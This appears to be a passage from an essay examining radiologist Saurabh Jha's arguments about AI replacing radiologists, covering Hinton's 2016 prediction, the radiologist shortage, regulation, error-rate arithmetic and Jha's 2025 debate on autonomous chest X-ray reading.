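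Jha wrote that Hinton was "no Nostradamus". American radiologists had little use for AI that merely made them faster, and Jha said that reading 20 more chest X-rays an hour excited him about as much as his annual meeting on billing rules. He found it ironic that venture capitalists had set out to replace radiologists in rich countries, but AI was instead spreading through tuberculosis programmes in the poorest ones. He wrote that AI was already saving lives in Africa, but he gave no figures.

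The African machines complicate Jha's case against Hinton because they read images autonomously, which was supposed to be too difficult or too risky in Philadelphia. Part of the difference is that they look mainly for one disease, but much of it is that a patient in a remote Nigerian town has no alternative to an AI reading. This suggests that American radiologists kept their work partly because they were available to do it.

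### Narrow algorithms and uniform reports

Jha (2024) returned to the technical limits in *Who will be the Third Umpire*, an editorial for the *National Medical Journal of India*. He starts from the view that reports of radiologists' death "were grossly exaggerated", though he does not name Hinton. He divides reading an image into detection, such as spotting a lung nodule, and inference, such as judging whether the nodule is cancer.

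His main explanation for the delay is that developers train each algorithm to find one thing, and each needs its own FDA approval. Radiologists look at the whole image and diagnose conditions such as heart failure from several signs together. Wachter describes a sales demonstration in which an AI found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone it hadn't been trained on. He says approval can cost over $1 million for each use.

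Adding more algorithms does not solve the problem, because their false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs ten on every scan, each with 95% specificity and making its mistakes independently. The chance that a healthy patient triggers no alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of healthy patients would need a radiologist's attention.

Jha also worries about AI that detects what radiologists cannot, such as very early signs of cancer or dementia. He asks how anyone would know that a finding is real if no person can see it. This is a serious difficulty, but researchers can sometimes resolve it by following the patients to see who falls ill. His other concern, overdiagnosis, is harder to rule out this way, because once doctors treat an early cancer, nobody can tell whether it would have harmed that patient. Researchers would need to compare large groups with and without the AI and wait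 years for the results.

The editorial also criticises radiologists. Jha says they have standardised their reports so thoroughly that nobody can tell one radiologist from another, which gives AI cleaner examples to learn from. Heart scans have become largely measurement, and he doubts that measuring how much blood the heart pumps requires so many years of training. If every radiologist follows the same rule for a small nodule, they will all "be wrong in the same way". Before 2016, he had warned about reducing radiology to a user manual. By 2024, he thought radiologists had moved from inference towards detection and measurement, the parts of the job that AI can most easily take over.

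### Tractors and bank tellers

Jha nevertheless expected automation to leave work for people. He compared AI to tractors, which replaced farmers who used scythes "but not farmers", and wrote that automation had historically created more jobs than it destroyed. That may be true of the whole economy, but a particular profession can still lose jobs. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) uses farming as an example of jobs that disappeared while new ones arose elsewhere.

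Bessen, an economist, has a better example for Jha's side. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, and between 1988 and 2004 the average city branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. But cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more, and the number of city branches rose 43%. Tellers also spent more time selling services and dealing with customers. By these figures, the number of city tellers fell only about 7%, and Bessen found no overall decline. Fortune (2026) likewise described total teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

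After that, the number of tellers fell 44%, from 607,960 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* to 340,820 in the same survey for May 2023. In 2012 the bureau had projected slight growth, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020. It now counts 339,200 tellers for 2025 and expects a further 13% fall by 2035.

Online banking caused much of the decline in teller jobs. The Richmond Fed describes how cash machines took over some of the work inside branches, whereas phone banking gave customers less reason to visit, which led banks to close branches. Assistive AI resembles the cash machine because a radiologist still handles every scan, while autonomous reading is more like phone banking. The tellers' history therefore supports Jha's view that a job can survive the loss of many of its tasks, but only while customers still need the person who does it.

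The comparison with bank tellers has limits. A teller needs only about a month of training, and a teller's mistakes do not endanger patients' lives. Cheaper scan reading may also increase demand less than cheaper branches did, since most American patients do not pay the full price of a scan themselves. The number of scans has still grown quickly, for other reasons.

### Gödel and the third umpire

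Jha ends the editorial by arguing from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems that AI will need someone outside it. The first theorem says that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second says that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Jha takes the theorems to mean that systems cannot see themselves from the outside, and that people working with AI must supply that view.

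The theorems do not support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that they concern what can be proved from axioms. An image-reading network calculates a score from patterns in its training images, which is not a proof, and a biopsy can settle whether a nodule is cancer. The theorems also do not show that radiologists have any ability that machines lack. Even if AI did need an outside check, a second AI with different training might provide it.

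Jha's comparison with cricket works without Gödel. The umpires on the field make most decisions and occasionally refer one to a third umpire, who watches replays and has the last word. Jha says that when the two agree, they are almost certainly right. In the invented example, a scan that the AI flags has a 16% chance of showing disease. If a radiologist with the same sensitivity and specificity flags it too, and makes mistakes independently of the AI, the chance rises to 65%, well short of near certainty. Agreement that a scan is normal is much more reliable and would be wrong about once in 16,000 scans.

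In practice, however, AI and radiologists are unlikely to make independent mistakes. AI learns from radiologists' reports, and Jha noticed at Qure.ai that the AI's weaknesses were also radiologists' blind spots, such as the tops of the lungs and the areas behind the ribs. When both tend to miss the same things, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Jha wants radiologists to be the third umpire, overseeing AI, and perhaps to merge with pathologists into the information specialists he and Topol had proposed. But third umpires are useful because they review only a few decisions, so AI would have to read most scans alone and correctly choose which ones to refer. In the invented example, the missed patient is among the 883 whom the AI cleared, so no radiologist would see that scan. To find such errors, radiologists would have to recheck a sample of the cleared scans or follow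 what happened to the patients. This work takes skill, but it would probably need far fewer people than reading every scan.

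## 2025 and 2026: the shortage of radiologists and Jha's case for AI reading chest X-rays alone

The later of Hinton's two deadlines passed on 27 October 2026, while American hospitals were short of radiologists. Deena Mousa had described the shortage a year earlier in the Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez added newer figures in 2026. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* gives the latest number of residency places.

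| Measure | Latest figure | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic residency places | 1,208 in 2025 | Up 4% in a year |
| Diagnostic and interventional residency places | 1,478 in 2026 | Up 5% in a year |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025 | Up 9% in a year |
| Advertised jobs | 7,469 in May 2026 | 1,470 open for more than 60 days |

The two residency figures count different things. A 5% rise to 1,478 implies about 1,408 places in 2025, so Mousa's 1,208 probably leaves out about 200 in interventional radiology, the branch that carries out procedures. That branch is growing faster, with 12% more places compared with 2% more in diagnostic radiology among residencies that begin in the second year after medical school (AuntMinnie, 2026).

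The pay figure comes from Medscape and the job count from RadBoard.io, a recruiting platform. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, apparently without adjusting for inflation. Medscape's $571,000 was a 9% increase, so the two figures probably describe consecutive years.

US graduates filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020, according to Wachter, who says students thought the career too risky. Fear of AI may have contributed, but the share was already falling before Hinton's prediction. The number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology then nearly doubled by 2024. The applicant pool has since shrunk twice, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) and its 2026 successor.

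The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to keep growing until 2055, and Knowable Magazine puts the growth at 26% or more over three decades. Jha once compared such forecasts to phrenology. A forecast to 2055 deserves even less trust, because it depends on a guess about what AI will do by then.

### More scans, and little help from AI

The shortage shows that AI has not cut the need for radiologists below the supply, but AI may still have saved some work, because demand was rising for other reasons. Americans are getting older, cancer rates are rising, and more people have health insurance. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures Quiroz-Gutierrez takes from the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. The number of active radiologists grew only about 10% in ten years. AI could therefore have done a tenth of the work and still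 left a shortage.

Hospitals are also short of technologists, and image-reading software does not do their job. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than is normal for a labour market of its size. Jones runs workforce programmes at a hospital system that trains technologists, so he has a stake in the subject. But a shortage of both radiologists and technologists suggests that much of the problem comes from the volume of scans and the slow supply of trained people.

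Reading scans faster can increase demand for them. Mousa writes that when Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got results sooner and ordered more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Pay is a better test of demand for radiologists than headcount. In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, Ben West points out that training places limit the number of radiologists, so a fall in demand might lower their wages without reducing their numbers. Their wages have risen instead.

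AI could hardly have lowered them much, because radiologists relied on it so little. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying it reported a high degree of success. Perrone reported the same year an estimate that 2% of practices used AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 48%, though the two may define use differently. A lack of products doesn't explain the low use, since by early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices, three-quarters of them for radiology.

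### Hinton's admission

Hinton revised his forecast in an email to Steve Lohr of the *New York Times*, who published it on 14 May 2025. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) records that Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's new forecast is much milder. He now expects a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, making radiologists more accurate and far more efficient, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. Most radiologists were already predicting this kind of assistive AI. Limiting the 2016 claim to image analysis doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

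Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing AI that matches or exceeds physicians at reading images, despite what he got wrong about the job market. This narrower claim should be tested separately from his prediction about jobs.

### How well AI reads images now

Whether AI can read images alone depends on the task. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, found that AI working directly from the images could perform at the level Japan expects of a qualified specialist. Exams are a poor guide to a radiologist's working day, in which many scans show nothing wrong, though in 2016 this result would have looked like strong support for Hinton.

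Radiologists did better in two other 2026 comparisons:

- Hatamikia (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, gave mammograms from 179 women to three radiologists and four general-purpose models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 Pro. On ordinary mammograms the radiologists made the right decision about a biopsy 85% to 90% of the time, and the models 61% to 75%. With an injected dye that makes tumours easier to see, the models reached 69% to 83% and the radiologists 87% to 92%.
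- *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found three radiologists more accurate than every system it tested on a balanced set of chest X-ray questions. Some of the systems ignored the image when answering, which recalls the Qure.ai algorithm that read the letters in the corner.

Companies have since released stronger general-purpose models, so Hatamikia's gap may already be smaller.

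AI comes closest to matching radiologists at writing chest X-ray reports. In a study that ReachMD describes, chest radiologists judged 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable. The AI was more sensitive to abnormalities that needed follow-up, but less specific. It looked weaker under a stricter standard, and most radiologists surveyed did not think it reliable enough to replace a human report. An editorial on what appears to be the same study placed such AI between residents and fully qualified radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

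Radiology software is also taking on broader tasks. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 the vendor Aidoc released a study of First Read, which drafts complete reports. The study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. First Read is still investigational, but if software like it reaches hospitals, it will weaken Jha's 2024 explanation that AI lags because each algorithm looks for one thing.

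### Jobs that the law protects

Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Mousa adds that many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

The FDA also requires more of autonomous software. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool matches those already on the market, whereas an autonomous tool must also recognise images it should not read. Mousa's example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, needs two sharp photographs of each retina, and refers the patient to a specialist if the quality is poor. Its maker compensates clinics for errors if the clinics follow these rules.

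West argues that protections like these make radiology a bad guide to what AI will do to other jobs. In a random sample of ten radiology AI products, he found none that a patient could legally use without a professional. Only one had a billing code, which clinics could use only alongside human work. The sample is small, and a reader replied that patients were never going to buy the software themselves. The reader wrote that the realistic threat is a hospital sending its scans to an AI company. The reader also suggested that the rules may exist partly because the software isn't good enough yet, in which case they don't separately explain why radiologists have kept their jobs.

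Some employers would like the rules to change. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that if regulation changed, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that Katz wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. The head of a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances said this would be a "game-changer".

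David Lubarsky, another hospital chief on the panel, said that a negative result from his system's AI was wrong about three times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. That rate is low partly because most women who have a mammogram are healthy. If 50 of 10,000 women had cancer, software that cleared everyone would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Getting down to three would still be impressive, since the AI would have to find about 47 of the 50 cancers. But Lubarsky's figure doesn't show how many healthy women the AI flags, and therefore how much work remains for radiologists.

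Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, said AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients, though he offered no figures either. Jack Brunner, Los Angeles County's director of radiology, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. In Seth's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a radiologist at the company Rad AI accepts that the economics may be compelling but considers replacement premature.

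### The debate with Gefter

Jha had already gone further than Katz on chest X-rays. On 4 December 2025, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), he argued that AI should interpret and report them on its own. His opponent was Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at Penn. Klenske, who covered the debate for the society's *Daily Bulletin*, does not mention Hinton.

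Jha and Gefter both started from the fact that chest X-rays are extremely common. Jha thought this was why hospitals should automate reading them, because radiologists spend too much time on simple cases and too little on complex ones. Gefter agreed that the workload was unsustainable, but thought the high volume was a reason for caution. He wanted AI to draft reports and gather the patient's earlier scans and clinical data, with a radiologist still in charge.

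Jha argued that the chest X-ray no longer has any inferential value. He said doctors once used it to diagnose patients but now use it to manage known disease or to confirm that a procedure, such as placing a feeding tube, worked. He concluded that reading one requires neither a medical degree nor radiology training, and that AI can do it. Gefter replied that AI lacks the reasoning and grasp of context that complex cases need. He called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future".

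Jha's premise fits intensive care much better than it fits a clinic. For the patients in Vellore whose X-rays had gone unread, the X-ray was a diagnostic test. Tuberculosis screening, the use of AI that Jha most admires, is also diagnostic. He knows that work first-hand, having travelled to Nepal with Qure.ai's chief executive (Nabhan, 2023, *AI in Global Medicine and Underserved Countries*).

His remaining argument was that a radiologist who has to check every X-ray gains no efficiency from AI. "The whole point of AI is to increase efficiency," he said. He had made the same complaint earlier about the helper who will not drive. Gefter thought a radiologist and AI working together could be more accurate than either alone, but Jha said some studies had found that chest radiologists did worse with AI.

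### Does a human check make AI better or worse?

Klenske does not name the studies Jha had in mind. The closest published evidence mostly concerns mammograms, and some of it is old. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half the cancers. A second group read the same images without prompts and found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors were reassured when no prompt appeared. A 2011 review found that clinicians given incorrect computer advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those working unaided. Knowable Magazine also reports a study in which wrong AI predictions sharply reduced experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms.

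These findings show that bad advice does harm, but not that radiologists do worse on average with AI that is usually right. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a study of 296 patients, AI help improved the quality of chest X-ray reports and cut reading time by 18.3%.

Jha's case needs a different comparison, between AI alone and AI with a radiologist checking it. Suppose AI reads 950 of 1,000 X-rays correctly. A radiologist then catches 30% of its 50 errors, which fixes 15, but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct readings, which adds 19 new errors and brings the total to 54. To reduce the number of errors, this radiologist would have to overrule fewer than 1.6% of the correct readings. Langlotz is right that radiologists will find some of what AI misses, but they also have to avoid overruling it when it is right. This calculation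 treats all errors as equal, though, and a hospital might accept several extra false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, thinks departments can manage this by tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. She told Knowable Magazine that someone should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 results from software known to be 95% accurate.

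Topol, Jha's co-author from 2016, prefers to keep people and machines apart. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, he and Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher, proposed three ways to divide the work, according to RSNA:

- AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
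- The department allocates cases by difficulty, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

The third option comes closest to Jha's proposal. But Jha would hand over a whole type of examination to AI, while Rajpurkar and Topol would sort individual cases and test the arrangement in pilot programmes first. They say the evidence supports neither complete automation nor constant collaboration. Sorting by case deals better with the variety of chest X-rays, since an X-ray to check a feeding tube and one to investigate a smoker's persistent cough need not go to the same reader. But it also requires a reliable way to sort the cases.

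Rajpurkar said the conversation would change once AI could handle the breadth of a senior resident's work. The editorial that placed AI between residents and qualified radiologists suggests that AI is roughly at a senior resident's level in one part of that work, chest X-ray reports.

### Jha's ten-year retrospective

Jha returned to the subject on 22 December 2025 on an RSNA podcast, which RSNA (2025) describes as a conversation about real value versus hype. In 2026 he appeared on Jacob Goldstein's Pushkin podcast, *What's Your Problem*, in an episode that opens with Hinton's prediction and the question of what happened. Jha answered, among other things, that AI still has not made radiologists faster or more productive, and that a successful model would have to be nearly perfect.

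The first claim is most convincing for software that only marks findings. In July 2026, Langlotz still thought such software could slow radiologists down (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). The claim is less convincing for software that drafts reports, given the 18.3% saving on chest X-rays and Kottler's report of robust efficiency gains from generative AI (Hall, *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, 2026).

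Jha also distinguished AI's benefits for experts from its risks for novices. Autonomous chest X-ray reading would add to the worry about "never-skilling". Wu (2026) also expresses this worry in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*.

### The hardest diagnosis

Jha has long considered "normal" the hardest diagnosis, a view he set out in a 2023 article for JAMA and repeated to Goldstein. This view is in tension with his position in the debate, because AI that reports every chest X-ray has to identify the normal ones, and nobody would catch a tumour it missed.

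He could respond in two ways. First, if a doctor wants to know only whether a tube is in the right place, the AI doesn't have to declare the whole image normal. But Conway's objection that the same image may show something else would still apply. Second, people may find it just as hard to judge whether an image is normal. The three radiologists in Qure.ai's test did not always agree on this, so AI might need only to match them. But then Jha would have to give up his demand that AI be nearly perfect, or explain why radiologists don't have to be.

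*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (2026) found that AI models did much better on normal images than on abnormal ones, for which even the best models wrote error-free reports less than 45% of the time. Those models probably date from 2025 or earlier. More importantly, the gap doesn't show that AI can reliably identify normal X-rays, because a model that tends to label images normal will do well on normal ones whether or not it can detect disease. Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the AI clears 95% of the healthy patients but also 10% of the sick ones. It would clear 695 people, 30 of them wrongly, or about one in 23.

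In Britain, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting AI report only the normal X-rays without a human, a narrower plan than Jha's. Reporting normal X-rays is, by Jha's own account, the hardest part of the job, even though starting there sounds cautious.
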